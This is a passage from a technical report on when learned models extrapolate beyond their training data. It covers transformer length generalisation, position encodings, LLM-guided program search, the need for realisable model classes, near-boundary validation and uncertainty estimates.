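The bounds so far assume that the training set contains every string up to the required length. With 50 different symbols there are nearly 10¹⁷ strings of length 10, so real training sets contain only a sample of the possible strings. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider both the number of strings and their length. The transformers they study have fixed precision and receive no information about position.

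They represent the comparison between two such transformers as an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. Deleting a symbol that leaves the state unchanged doesn't affect where the automaton ends, so if the longest possible chain of state changes has C steps, every reachable disagreement appears on some string of at most C symbols.

But a random string of C symbols is unlikely to go through the whole chain. In their bound, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the probability of at least C successes in K trials, where K is the training length and each trial succeeds with probability 1/|Σ|. With two symbols and C = 10, this probability is 1/1,024 for K = 10 and 59% for K = 20, so doubling the length cuts the number of examples by a factor of about 600. Strings longer than 20 help little more, since the probability cannot exceed 1.

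In one experimental task, the model must decide whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. The answer is always "no" for strings shorter than 15 letters. It is "yes" for about three in a million random strings of exactly 15 letters, and for about 92% of those with 75. Training data made up only of short strings therefore contains almost no "yes" examples.

Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on this task and two others, then tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. For the same total number of training symbols, fewer but longer strings often gave much better results. More complicated true functions needed longer training strings and more of them, while the size of the trained model mattered relatively little. These results match the pattern of the bounds, but the constants in the bounds are too large for them to predict actual training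 lengths at ordinary precision.

An older experiment on addition, which Yang and colleagues describe, also suggests that length is the main limit. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. After training on 30 digits, models could add 60-digit numbers, and beyond a certain number of training examples, more made little difference. Arbitrary addition is outside the limit-transformer class, but a model can still work over a limited range of lengths.

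### Features for positions

A model can also fail on longer strings because it was never trained on positions that far along. Aguilar and colleagues isolated this problem with a task in which the input symbols were random and the correct output depended only on position. They filled a table with P labels, each chosen at random from 256 possibilities. The correct output at position t was the table's entry for t mod P, so the labels repeated every P positions. Training used the first 4P positions, and testing used the next 2P.

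They used a Transformer and two *state-space models*, Mamba and S4D, which process a string by updating an internal state. All three received a *position encoding*, a vector added to each symbol to mark its place. With a period of 256, the error rates at unseen positions were as follows:

| Position encoding | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Fourier features | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
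| Standard sinusoidal | 99.1% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Learned vector for each position | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Learned Fourier features | 66.3% | 66.3% | 32.9% |

Random guessing would give 99.6%. All twelve combinations had a training error of 0.0%, so the training data gave no sign of the difference.

The exact Fourier features, sin(2πt/P) and cos(2πt/P), give each new position the same encoding as a position in the training data, as they did for the sine wave. For periods from 64 to 512, the average error with these features never exceeded about 0.2%. Aguilar and colleagues also tested a period of 128 out to 4,096 positions, or 32 periods, and the error stayed that low.

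Standard sinusoidal encodings also consist of waves, but their wavelengths are fixed and do not depend on P, so a new position gets a combination of values that never occurred in training. Learned vectors fail because training never updates the vectors for positions beyond the training length. Huang and colleagues avoided this by placing each short string at a random offset within the longest context, so that the vectors for later positions were also trained.

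Learned Fourier features have adjustable frequencies, so the model class contains the correct solution, but training did not reliably find it, as with the sine of unknown frequency. The averages and the spread between runs indicate that one of the three Mamba runs and two of the three S4D runs succeeded, while the others were close to chance.

A model can sometimes produce the periodic signal itself. S4D, whose internal state can oscillate, reached 0.0% error without a position encoding when the state was small and the period was 512. With larger states, which can represent more functions, the average error was above 80%.

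### Searching for a program

Another approach is to search for a program that computes the rule instead of training a network to imitate it. A program such as "count the 1s and check whether the total is odd" works at every length. There are finitely many short programs, so the bound for finite classes from the beginning of the report applies. With 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten, there are 10²⁰ possible programs. About 500 examples are enough to get the error below 10% with 99% confidence on inputs like those in training, but 10²⁰ programs are too many to test.

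In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave 100 labelled examples to a language model, GPT-5, and asked it for up to five candidate Python programs. A checker ran each program on another 100 examples, without showing GPT-5 the results, and kept the one with the fewest errors.

On strings of length 100, the selected programs were 100% accurate on four versions of parity and on recognising palindromes, balanced brackets of two types and prime numbers, among other tasks. Transformers trained on the same 200 examples stayed close to 50% accuracy on parity, whether or not they were pretrained. Even with 100,000 examples, a transformer trained from scratch fitted its training data perfectly but remained near chance on the parity of ten unknown positions.

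Most of these tasks probably appeared in the language model's training data. Accuracy fell to 80.6% when the task was to decide whether the input plus 47 is prime. The method failed completely on a label computed from SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input, where the selected program scored 50.1%. A short program can compute that label, so the class contains the true function, but the examples give the language model almost no information about it.

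Singhal and colleagues also gave the method strings of length 10 and tested the resulting programs on lengths up to 100. The programs' accuracy stayed high, and was perfect for finding a fixed pattern and for the parity of three positions, while the trained networks' accuracy fell towards 50%. This success cannot come from the checker, because its examples also had length 10. In a string of ten bits, an eight-bit pattern can start only at the first, second or third position, so the programs "look for the pattern anywhere" and "look for the pattern at the first three positions" get the same score from the checker. Only the first works on longer strings, and the method succeeds because the language model tends to write programs like it.

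## Must the class contain the true function exactly?

If a class contains the true function and has unique continuation, noiseless data are enough for perfect extrapolation. Rowan makes the converse claim that data-driven models generalise outside the training region *only* when their class contains the true function and the data identify their parameters.

### The argument for necessity

Rowan mainly argues that nothing corrects a model's predictions where it has no data, so a modeller with the wrong class would have to be "extraordinarily lucky" to get them right. On this view, the ability to generalise comes from the choice of class, and no amount of data can supply it. As for identifiability, Rowan fitted ten neural networks with different random starting weights to the same noiseless data. Their predictions agreed inside the training region but tended to diverge outside it, and enlarging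 the region did not help.

Rowan also appeals to engineering experience. An engineer can measure a metal's stiffness on a small test piece and use it to calculate how a part of a different shape will deform, without knowing how far the test piece was stretched. Rowan says this works because the equations of elasticity have the right form.

The paper's worked example is the steady-state Allen–Cahn equation, which describes a substance that spreads out and reacts. The task is to predict the final pattern of the substance from the rate at which it enters at each point. Rowan compares four methods:

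- The first uses the Allen–Cahn equation itself and fits its two unknown constants.
- SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) builds an equation from a few terms in a list of nine, which includes the correct ones.
- The third also solves an equation, but a neural network replaces its terms.
- A neural operator is a network that goes directly from input to pattern, without an equation.

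All four fitted the training data, but only the first two extrapolated. Rowan admits it is unclear how to prove the general claim. The example does not prove it either, because two failures do not show that every mismatched class fails. The neural operator also extrapolated better than the network inside an equation, although its form is further from the true one.

### Exact recovery, small error and luck

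Whether the class must contain the true function depends on what counts as generalising. If generalising means recovering the true function exactly at every input, then realisability is necessary, because the fitted function belongs to the class and would have to equal the true function.

Even exact recovery does not require identifying the parameters. For the quadratic networks described earlier, identifying the function was enough. Rowan mentions this kind of case in a footnote but assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions.

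Rowan's formal definition of generalising is much weaker than exact recovery. It requires the error to stay below a user-chosen threshold on a bounded region outside the training data. The region has to be bounded because even a small error in a fitted constant can make the prediction error grow without limit as the input grows. Under this definition, the claim that the class must contain the true function exactly is false.

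A model class can predict well outside its training data without containing the true function. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², defines such a class, with m as the free parameter. According to relativity, the true energy is not exactly proportional to v² over any range of speeds. But someone who estimates m from measurements below 1 km/s can predict the energy at 10 km/s to within about one part in a billion. The error grows with speed, and at half the speed of light the formula gives a value 19% too low.

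A class that does not contain the true function can even predict better than one that does. Suppose the true function is x + 0.001x², and we have 100 readings from [0, 1] with noise of standard deviation 0.1. On [2, 3], a fitted straight line has a typical error of about 0.07, almost all of it from noise. A fitted parabola has a typical error of about 0.56, even though the class of parabolas contains the true function. The extra coefficient is hard to estimate from such a narrow range, and the effect of its error on predictions grows quickly outside that range. The parabola needs about 1.8 million readings to predict better than the line.

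We can explain these successes in advance. Newton's formula is close to the truth throughout the region, so the bound for nearly correct classes limits its error. Periodicity can also explain success, as it did for the network with Fourier features.

A prediction can be right at a single point by luck, as the straight-line continuation of the sine from π/2 was at 7.85. Rowan is right that such a coincidence is unlikely to hold over a whole region, but there can be a good reason why a class that doesn't contain the true function still predicts closely.

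### Chemistry and planets

Aguilar and colleagues tested how much the right class helps in a simulated chemical reaction between two substances. The concentration x₁ of the first substance changes at the rate

F − Bx₁ − Rx₁x₂

where F is a constant inflow, B sets the outflow and R sets the speed of the reaction. The second substance follows the same rule with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. Both concentrations were between 0.4 and 1.2 in training, and the test region was the rest of the square from 0 to 2.

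| Method | Input | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1, x₁, x₁x₂ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 1, x₁, x₁x₂ | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Neural network | x₁, x₂ | 0.5% | 24.4% |

With the right features, the rate is a plane, and least squares can fit only planes. The network can also fit curved surfaces, so the same features helped it much less. SINDy recovered the rate almost exactly from x₁ and x₂ alone, because the formula needs only their product and first powers. The class can therefore contain more than the true formula if the fitting method can still find the right terms.

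These results are another case of exact recovery, but they are weak evidence that the class must contain the true function exactly, because the only mismatched class in the comparison is a neural network.

The data on planets are more informative because Aguilar and colleagues also tried several classes that were only slightly wrong. The task is again to predict the orbital periods of planets farther from their stars than those in training. The first row is the log-log fit of Kepler's third law described earlier, and the other rows use different inputs:

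| Inputs to least squares | Error on closer planets | Error on farther planets |
|---|---|---|
| log distance, log mass of star | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| log distance, mass of star | 7.6% | 14.1% |
| log distance, log radius of star | 8.4% | 16.3% |
| log distance only | 16.4% | 21.2% |
| distance, mass of star | 26.0% | 63.1% |

The middle three classes do not contain Kepler's law, but their errors outside the training range are moderate and smaller than those of the neural network given the correct logarithms. When the network was given raw distance and mass instead, its error was 79.0%, although it fitted the closer planets to within 6.9%.

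The error of more flexible methods rose more sharply. SINDy had the lowest error, 2.1%, when given both logarithms. Its error was 107.9% with log distance alone, and above 9,999% with log distance and untransformed mass. A slightly wrong class can therefore give a small error or a very large one, depending on how flexible its functions are outside the training data.

Even the best class does not contain the true function exactly. Newton's version of the law uses the combined mass of star and planet, which would change the period of a planet like Jupiter by about 0.05%. The planetary data therefore support the view that a class only has to nearly contain the true function for the error to be small on a bounded region. They are not a fully independent test, however, because astronomers often use Kepler's law to calculate a planet's distance from its period.

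### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict orbits well without containing the law behind them in a usable form. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search instead returned complicated formulas that differed between samples of solar systems.

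The accurate predictions were for orbits like those in training, where a good approximation is enough. The experiment supports Rowan's distinction between summarising data and finding the mechanism that produced them. It does not show that a model must find the mechanism to keep its error small outside the training region, because the new task was to predict a different quantity, not unfamiliar kinds of orbit.

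### Across five phase transitions

Wei and colleagues tested approximate membership directly in their phase-transition experiments. Each of their five systems changes behaviour at a critical value of a parameter such as temperature. They trained each method on one side of the critical value and tested it on an adjacent region that extended past that value. They drew 2,000 training points per run, chose each method's settings using only the training region, and averaged the results over five runs.

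They compared polynomials, random Fourier features, a neural network and *Gaussian processes*, which predict from assumptions about how strongly the function's values at different inputs are related. The table gives the average error in the test region as a percentage of the standard deviation of the true values there.

| System | Polynomial | Random Fourier features | Gaussian process | Neural network |
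|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 7.8% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Mixture of two substances | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 36.5% |
| Electron in a vibrating lattice | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 39.5% |
| Superconductor | 11.9% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Heated fluid | 11.2% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

The superconductor data are laboratory measurements, and the other data come from formulas or simulations. For the four systems whose data include a well-defined critical point, the first three methods located it to within 5%. The neural network missed it by 11% to 34%.

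A smooth function can extrapolate across a phase transition if the quantity it models changes smoothly there. For the magnet, the methods learned the free energy as a function of temperature T and magnetisation m. The magnet settles at the value of m where the free energy is lowest. Above the critical temperature that value is zero, and below it there are two equally low points on either side of zero. The free energy changes smoothly with temperature, and only the position of its lowest point changes abruptly. If Wei and colleagues had used the settled magnetisation as the training output, every training value would have been zero, with no sign of a transition.

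### How wrong were the polynomials?

Wei and colleagues place only the magnet exactly in the polynomial class, but their formula for its free energy is

½(1 − 1.5/T)m² + (1.5/T)³m⁴/12 + 0.01

This is a polynomial in m but not in T, because it divides by T. So none of the five true functions is exactly in the class.

The polynomials work because 1/T is close to a polynomial over both the training temperatures, 2 to 3, and the test temperatures, 1 to 2. Expanding 1/T as a sixth-degree Taylor polynomial around 2.5 gives an error of about 0.001% at T = 2 and about 3% at T = 1. At T = 10, far outside this range, the same polynomial gives about 219 instead of 0.1. The magnet example therefore supports the reading that requires only a small error on a bounded region.

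The m⁴ term is harder to approximate. Wei and colleagues selected a polynomial of total degree eight for the magnet, so m⁴ can be multiplied by at most the fourth power of T. A fourth-degree Taylor polynomial for 1/T³ around 2.5 falls 42% short of the true value at T = 1. A least-squares fit may give a different polynomial, but this shortfall suggests why the magnet's error was larger than the mixture's.

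The mixture's free energy contains logarithms of the composition, so it looks less like a polynomial than the magnet's does, but at any fixed composition it is exactly linear in temperature. The composition covers the same range in training and testing, so the polynomial has to approximate the logarithms only where it has data. Temperature leaves the training range, but the polynomial can represent the linear dependence on it exactly.

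Wei and colleagues also used physical knowledge to choose the polynomial degree for the electron, the superconductor and the fluid's dependence on heating. Every test region begins at the edge of the training region and is no wider. The results therefore do not show that low-degree polynomials can extrapolate across every transition or over arbitrary distances.

### When the neural network won

The heated fluid is the exception. When the heating is strong, the fluid circulates and mixes. When it is weak, the fluid stays still and its temperature falls steadily from bottom to top. This pattern is the same however weak the heating is. The models were trained on strong heating and predicted the temperature profile for weaker heating.

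Outside the training data, the network's predictions hardly changed with the heating. The true profile does not change below the transition either, so the network had the lowest error. A polynomial that varies above the transition cannot be exactly constant below it.

Of the five results, this is the closest to luck. The network had no data from the still fluid, and the same tendency to level off or continue in a straight line hurt it on the other systems. Someone who knew that the profile stops changing could have chosen such a method deliberately, but the training data did not show that it does. The network also misplaced the transition. Its 10.8% error is in the logarithm of the heating strength, so the heating strength itself was wrong by a factor of about two. The Gaussian process was wrong by about 15%.

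### Being right in the direction of extrapolation

Wei and colleagues also tried four networks with more structure on the magnet and the superconductor. None recovered the behaviour on the other side of the transition. Two had waves built in, and their errors on the magnet were 118% and 168%, much worse than the plain network's. A third was penalised during training for breaking known physical rules, such as the magnet's symmetry between m and −m. It learned the symmetry but still had an error of 117%.

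The fourth used the correct formula for the magnet's dependence on magnetisation,

a(T)m² + b(T)m⁴ + c(T)

and left a small neural network to learn the three functions of temperature. Its error was 22.1%, better than the plain network's but almost three times the polynomial's. The free energy has two low points only if a(T) is negative. In the training data a(T) is always positive, and the network's version never crossed zero. The formula was right in m, which stayed within its training range, and unconstrained in T, which did not.

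Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, supply structure in the other direction. Their models simulate physical systems, including a shallow fluid and charged particles, and have to predict what happens when a physical constant such as gravity takes a new value. They assume that the constant θ enters the equations of motion as

θ · g(z) + h(z)

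where z is the state of the system and small networks learn the unknown parts of g and h. If training covers θ = 1 and θ = 2, subtracting the first rate of change from the second gives g, and then h follows. The rate at θ = 5 is 5g + h, although θ = 5 never occurred in training.

The structured models predicted the effects of unseen values of several constants, including gravity. Networks of the same size without this structure did no better than chance. The structured models failed when the constant entered in a way nobody had specified, for example as an exponent. Their errors were then 7 to a billion times as large as on familiar cases, while models given the missing relation succeeded.

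So the class needs approximately the right form only in the variables that take values outside the training data, and a flexible fit can handle the others. This works only while g and h are accurate in the states that the simulation reaches. If stronger gravity pushes the fluid to heights that never occurred in training, the networks have to extrapolate too.

### DNA and tissue images

In some problems nobody can write down the true function, so finding a class that contains it exactly is not a practical goal. Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers to recognise which 300-letter pieces of yeast DNA code for proteins, then tested them on five other species. Some of the models also received features based on the genetic code. Coding DNA consists of three-letter words, rarely contains a "stop" word before the end of a gene, and encodes a characteristic mix of amino acids.

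They measured the probability that a model ranks a random coding piece above a random non-coding one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models without these features scored between 0.45 and 0.82 on the other species, depending on the species and the position encoding. Models with all three features scored between 0.75 and 0.96, with the lowest score on the tuberculosis bacterium, whose DNA has a very different mix of letters from yeast's.

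The features also raised the score on yeast, from at most 0.78 to 0.96, so part of the benefit is unrelated to extrapolation. Still, they improved predictions for every species without giving the model an exact rule. This is evidence that approximately correct structure helps, although a score of 0.75 is far too low for reliable gene detection.

The tissue images are stronger evidence against the need for an exact physical model. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on images of lymph nodes from three hospitals to detect tumours, and tested it on a fourth hospital whose staining produced different colours. They used the same ranking score and compared several ways of treating the images first:

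| Treatment of the images | Score at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 0.754 |
| One random colour change, the same for every image | 0.631 |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.969 |
| Correction based on how dyes absorb light | 0.984 |
| Standardising each colour channel in each image | 0.987 |

All the models scored at least 0.995 on images from the original hospitals. The dye correction uses a physical law to separate the stains and redraw every image with the same stain colours. Standardisation worked at least as well without using the physics, by giving each colour channel of every image the same average and spread.

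Before the dye correction, 29% of the new hospital's images had average colours within the range that covered 95% of the training images. Afterwards, 95% did. As with the sine wave on the circle, the transformation turned most of the extrapolation into interpolation. It had to remove the differences between hospitals and keep the signs of a tumour, but it did not have to describe the staining correctly.

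## Can the training data show whether the assumption holds?

Training data can sometimes prove that a model class does not contain the true function, but they can never prove that it does. Suppose we fit a straight line to 200 readings of the sine on [−π, π], with noise of standard deviation 0.1. If the true function were a line, the mean squared residual would be close to the noise variance, 0.01. It is about 0.21, because the best line differs from the sine by a mean square of 0.20. Noise alone would essentially never produce such a large residual, so we can reject the class.

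This reasoning requires knowing the noise level, for example from repeated readings at the same input. It also requires that training found the best fit. In the position experiments, Aguilar and colleagues also trained Transformers with a single adjustable frequency. At a period of 256, these models' error inside the training window averaged 30%, although the class contains an exact solution.

Narrowing the range of the training data makes a wrong class harder to reject but does not improve the extrapolation. With the same noise, a test could easily detect from 200 readings that a line does not fit x² on [0, 1]. On [0.45, 0.55], the misfit is a hundred times smaller, and any test would need at least several hundred thousand readings to detect it reliably.

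### The best possible test

Aguilar and colleagues calculate a limit on what any method can learn from the window (Proposition 1). Suppose we know that the true function is one of two candidates, P₁ and P₂, whose root-mean-square difference under the training distribution is at most ε. We have n readings with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A test is any rule that takes the readings and names one of the candidates. It has one probability of being right if P₁ is true and another if P₂ is true, and the smaller of the two is at most

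Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The proof has three steps:

1. The smaller of two probabilities is at most their average, so it is enough to limit the average.
2. Fix the inputs, and treat the n outputs as a point in n-dimensional space. Each candidate also gives a point, and the distance S between these two points is the square root of Σᵢ (P₁(xᵢ) − P₂(xᵢ))². The best rule names the candidate whose point is nearer to the data. It is wrong only if the noise moves the data more than S/2 towards the other candidate. The noise in that direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so the rule is right with probability Φ(S/2σ).
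3. The inputs are random, and the average of S² is at most nε². As a function of S², the probability Φ(S/2σ) rises ever more slowly, so its average is at most its value at the average of S². This gives the bound.

With n = 200, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071, the expression inside Φ is 14.14 × 0.071 / 1 = 1.004, and Φ(1.004) = 0.842. So even the best test is wrong about 16% of the time for at least one of the candidates. Being right 99% of the time for both candidates would take at least about 1,070 readings.

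The sine and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial are much closer, with ε = 0.0016 on [−π, π]. If σ = 0.1, the success rate with 200 readings is at most 54.5%, barely better than guessing, and reaching 99% would take about 85,000 readings. For two of the bent sines, which agree exactly on the window, ε is zero and the limit is 50% however many readings we take.

The bound gives no information when the noise is low. For the sine and the Taylor polynomial with σ = 0.001, it is Φ(11.3), which is practically 1, the highest value any probability can take. Someone who knows both candidates exactly has a good test in that case, but the bound does not show that a method that has to fit its candidates to the data will choose correctly.

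### Cross-validation

People usually choose between model classes by *cross-validation*. In the five-fold version, they divide the training data into five parts, fit each class to four of them and measure its error on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested on each part once, then choose the class with the lowest average error.

In cross-validation, the held-out readings come from the same window as the readings used for fitting. If each class contains one of the two candidates, choosing a class amounts to guessing which candidate is true. The bound therefore covers cross-validation and any other score computed from readings in the window.

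Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four model classes, given 200 readings of the sine function from [−π, 0] with noise of 0.01. The classes were waves of the correct frequency, polynomials of degree seven, polynomials of degree nine, and straight lines. In 300 trials, cross-validation selected the waves 81.3% of the time and one of the polynomial classes the rest of the time.

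Cross-validation could not have reached this success rate by identifying the sine, because some polynomial of degree seven stays within about 0.000004 of the sine on this window. For these two candidates, the proof limits the average of a method's two success rates to 50.1%, so a method that is right 81.3% of the time when the sine is true can be right at most about 19% of the time when the polynomial is true. Cross-validation would have chosen the waves about equally often in either case.

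It favours the waves because they have two weights to fit instead of eight, so noise disturbs the fit less. This also explains why the success rate stayed near 80% when the noise ranged from 0.001 to 1. Aguilar and colleagues list this experiment among those with too little noise for their bound to matter, but the bound does matter for this pair.

Fit inside the window can also favour the wrong class, as it did slightly for the network whose frequency was 10% too low.

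### More data of the same kind

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar argument about scientific explanations. Suppose two mechanisms produce exactly the same distribution of data but give different answers to some question, such as what an intervention would do. Any rule for answering the question from the data then gives each answer with the same probability whichever mechanism is real. The rule's probabilities of being right under the two mechanisms therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. More data from the same source do not change this. Unlike the bound above, this argument needs no assumption about the noise.

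McCormick illustrates the problem with a simulation of Mendel's peas. Crossing two plants from the first hybrid generation gives round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's inheritance rule explains this ratio, but so does a rule that gives each pea the dominant form of each trait with probability 3/4, whatever its parents. For a cross between a hybrid and a wrinkled-green plant, Mendel's rule predicts that a quarter of the offspring will be wrinkled and green, while the other rule still predicts a sixteenth.

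In the simulation, 60 neural networks learned from 6,000 offspring of the first kind of cross and then predicted the second. Even among the networks that fitted best, the predicted probabilities had an average spread of 0.095. The spread fell to 0.029 when the training data instead included several labelled kinds of cross. One of these was the cross that the networks had to predict, so the result shows the value of collecting the right data, not an ability to extrapolate.

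McCormick argues that choosing the simplest explanation that fits adds an assumption, which researchers should state and test like any other. Cross-validation made this kind of choice in the sine experiment when it selected the smaller class, and the choice was right because the true function happened to be in that class.

None of this applies if the candidates produce different data inside the window. Shen and Meinshausen showed that this can happen when noise is added to the input before an increasing function is applied. We can partly check this assumption about the noise. In the earlier example with g(x) = x³, a tenth of the outputs exceed the median by more than 1 at x = 0, and by more than 7 at x = 1. If the same noise were added after the function, these two gaps would be equal. Equal gaps would therefore refute the assumption, but unequal gaps would not confirm it, because noise added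 afterwards might grow with x.

### Readings just past the boundary

Readings from outside the window can separate candidates that nearly agree inside it. Suppose the two candidates differ by at least ru at a distance u past the boundary, and that we take readings evenly from a strip of width δ. The average of r²u² over the strip is r²δ²/3, so the root-mean-square difference there is at least rδ/√3. It is certain to reach ε, the limit on the difference inside the window, once

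δ ≥ √3 · ε / r

This is Corollary 3 of Aguilar and colleagues. With ε = 0.071 and r = 1, the required width is 0.123. At that width, the corollary guarantees only that the candidates differ as much on the strip as they can inside the window. That difference may still be too small to choose between them reliably.

Proposition 2 in the same paper shows that if there are m readings in the strip and the candidates' root-mean-square difference at those inputs is g, the best test is right with probability Φ(√m · g / 2σ). In a strip ten times as wide as the minimum, g is about 0.71. With σ = 0.5, the test is then right 99.9% of the time with 20 readings from the strip, compared with at most 84.2% with 200 readings inside the window.

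In the experiment with four classes, Aguilar and colleagues also chose the class with the smallest error on 100 readings from [0, π], just past the training window. With this *near-boundary validation*, they chose the waves in all 300 trials. Someone who already has data on [−π, π] can fit on the left half and validate on the right, without new measurements.

That strip was as wide as the training window, so they also tried narrower strips. For the degree-seven polynomial, they estimated the minimum width √3 · ε / r at 0.017. The ranges below are for 10 to 100 readings in the strip, with noise of 0.01.

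| Width of strip | Share of training window | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 57–69% |
| 0.16 | 5% | 77–90% |
| 0.64 | 20% | 99% |
| 1.28 | 41% | 100% |

Near the minimum width, the method did worse than cross-validation. Across 144 combinations of width, number of readings and noise, its accuracy depended almost entirely on √m · g / σ. The method did better than cross-validation in all 71 combinations where this value was at least 6, and in only 4 of the other 73. An ideal test between two known candidates would need a value of only 1.8 to match cross-validation's 81.3% accuracy, but the method had to choose among four fitted classes.

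Readings from a strip cannot distinguish between candidates that differ only outside it. The method must also choose from the list it is given. If that list had not included waves, the method would still have chosen a polynomial or a line, and a low validation error on a narrow strip would not have shown that the choice was wrong.

### Sparse equations as a diagnostic

Aguilar and colleagues propose another check, based on SINDy, which builds an equation from a few terms in a list. For each feature map, they fit such an equation to the training data and measure its residual outside the window, scaled so that a perfect fit scores zero. A residual near zero suggests that the true function can be written simply using that feature map and list of terms.

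They tried this on 35 combinations of a function and a feature map. The residual was below 0.00005 for every combination they had labelled correct in advance, and above 0.09 for every one they had labelled wrong. The planetary data show how little the training residual reveals by comparison:

| Inputs to SINDy | Residual on closer planets | Residual on farther planets |
|---|---|---|
| log distance, log mass of star | 0.0007 | 0.012 |
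| log distance, mass of star | 0.0008 | 2.74 |

The check requires data from outside the window, because it compares predictions with the true outputs, or their rates of change, in that region. It therefore cannot replace such data.

A large residual also does not prove that the class lacks the true function. One combination labelled wrong used sin x and cos x for the function sin 2x. The derivative of sin 2x, 2(cos²x − sin²x), is a combination of terms on the list, but the sparse fit did not find it and left a residual of 0.096.

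The diagnostic failed on tanh(5 sin x cos 2x) because no list of terms that Aguilar and colleagues tried contained an exact formula. With six Fourier features, the residual was 0.185 inside the window and 0.189 outside. The poor fit inside the window already showed that the equation was wrong. They conclude that in such cases the diagnostic can show that none of the feature maps gives an exact fit, but cannot rank them.

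### Test inputs without labels

We often know which inputs we will need predictions for before we know their outputs. We can then check whether the functions in the class that fit the training data agree on those inputs. This addresses the uniqueness half of the problem, but the inputs alone cannot show whether the class contains the true function.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use this to build a learner for yes-or-no outputs that may abstain on some inputs. It works as follows:

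1. It fits a function h to the labelled training data.
2. It searches the class for another function that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining test inputs until it finds no such function.

If the class contains the true function, that function agrees with h on the training inputs. If it had disagreed with h on many of the remaining test inputs, the search would have found it and continued. So h must be right on most of the inputs where the learner still predicts.

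The learner is guaranteed to make few wrong predictions on the test inputs, even if an adversary chose them, and to abstain rarely on inputs like those in training. Both rates shrink roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many inputs the class can label in every possible way. The learner may still abstain on every test input if they all lie outside the training support.

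Suppose the training inputs lie in [0, 1], and the true answer is "yes" from 0.5 to 3 and "no" elsewhere. If the class contains all intervals, some intervals that fit the data include 5 and others do not, so the learner abstains at 5. If the class contains only rules of the form "yes above some threshold", every rule that fits the data gives "yes" at 5. The learner therefore predicts "yes", which is wrong, because this smaller class does not contain the true function.

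*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives a method that compares unlabelled test inputs with the training data, then accepts or rejects the test distribution as a whole. If it accepts, then with high probability its classifier has low error on the test distribution. The method must accept when the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, so it cannot simply reject every time. It may still reject a harmless shift.

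Their main advance is a set of efficient algorithms for several classes when the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. One of these classes is *halfspaces*, which output "yes" on one side of a flat boundary and "no" on the other. In the realisable case, a single halfspace must label both the training and test data correctly. Without that assumption, the error guarantee depends on the lowest combined training and test error that any single function in the class achieves, which nobody can measure without test labels.

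The guarantee from the transfer coefficient Γ also needs only unlabelled inputs, but it too depends on an assumption about the model class that we cannot check from those inputs.

### Uncertainty estimates

Another approach is to attach a margin of error to each prediction and hope that it widens outside the training data. Shen and Meinshausen use the term *extrapolation uncertainty* for the disagreement between models there. They note that one could estimate it by training several neural networks from different starting weights, or on different parts of the data, and comparing their predictions.

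Strong disagreement between the models shows that the data and the training method do not determine the prediction. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the prediction is correct, because all the models may make the same mistake, as straight lines fitted to different samples of x² do.

Pfister and Bühlmann build intervals that account for extrapolation. They start with a lower and an upper quantile of the outputs at each input, such as the levels that 5% and 95% of outputs fall below. They then assume, as before, that the derivatives of these quantile curves are no more extreme outside the support than inside it. The interval runs from the lowest value the lower quantile could take under this assumption to the highest value the upper quantile could take.

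For the sine on [−π, π] with noise of 0.1, the two quantiles are sin x − 0.16 and sin x + 0.16. If we restrict the first derivative, the interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.26 at π + 0.1, and from −4.9 to 4.9 at 7.85. An interval based only on the noise would be 0.33 wide at both points. With enough data, the wider intervals contain at least 90% of new outputs if the assumption about derivatives holds, but the training data cannot confirm that assumption.

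Gaussian processes give a variance with every prediction, which estimates the prediction's squared error. Wei and colleagues compared this variance with the actual squared error for the magnet and the superconductor. Inside the training region the two matched well, and nearly every true value was within two standard deviations of the prediction. Beyond the transition, the variance rose and fell with the error but was about ten times too small for the magnet and five times too small for the superconductor. The variance can therefore show where predictions are likely to be worst, but not how large the errors are.

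Once a Gaussian process's assumptions about smoothness and noise are fixed, its variance at a new input depends only on where the training inputs are. The variance can therefore reflect distance from the data, but not whether the true function violates those assumptions.

Wei and colleagues also tried estimating the error from a few labelled points in the test region. For the magnet, the estimate from 20 points was less than half the true error more often than not, and it became reliable only with several hundred points. Estimates from random samples are right on average, but small samples can easily miss the places where the error is concentrated. For example, if almost all of the squared error came from 3% of the region, 20 random points would all miss that part 54% of the time.
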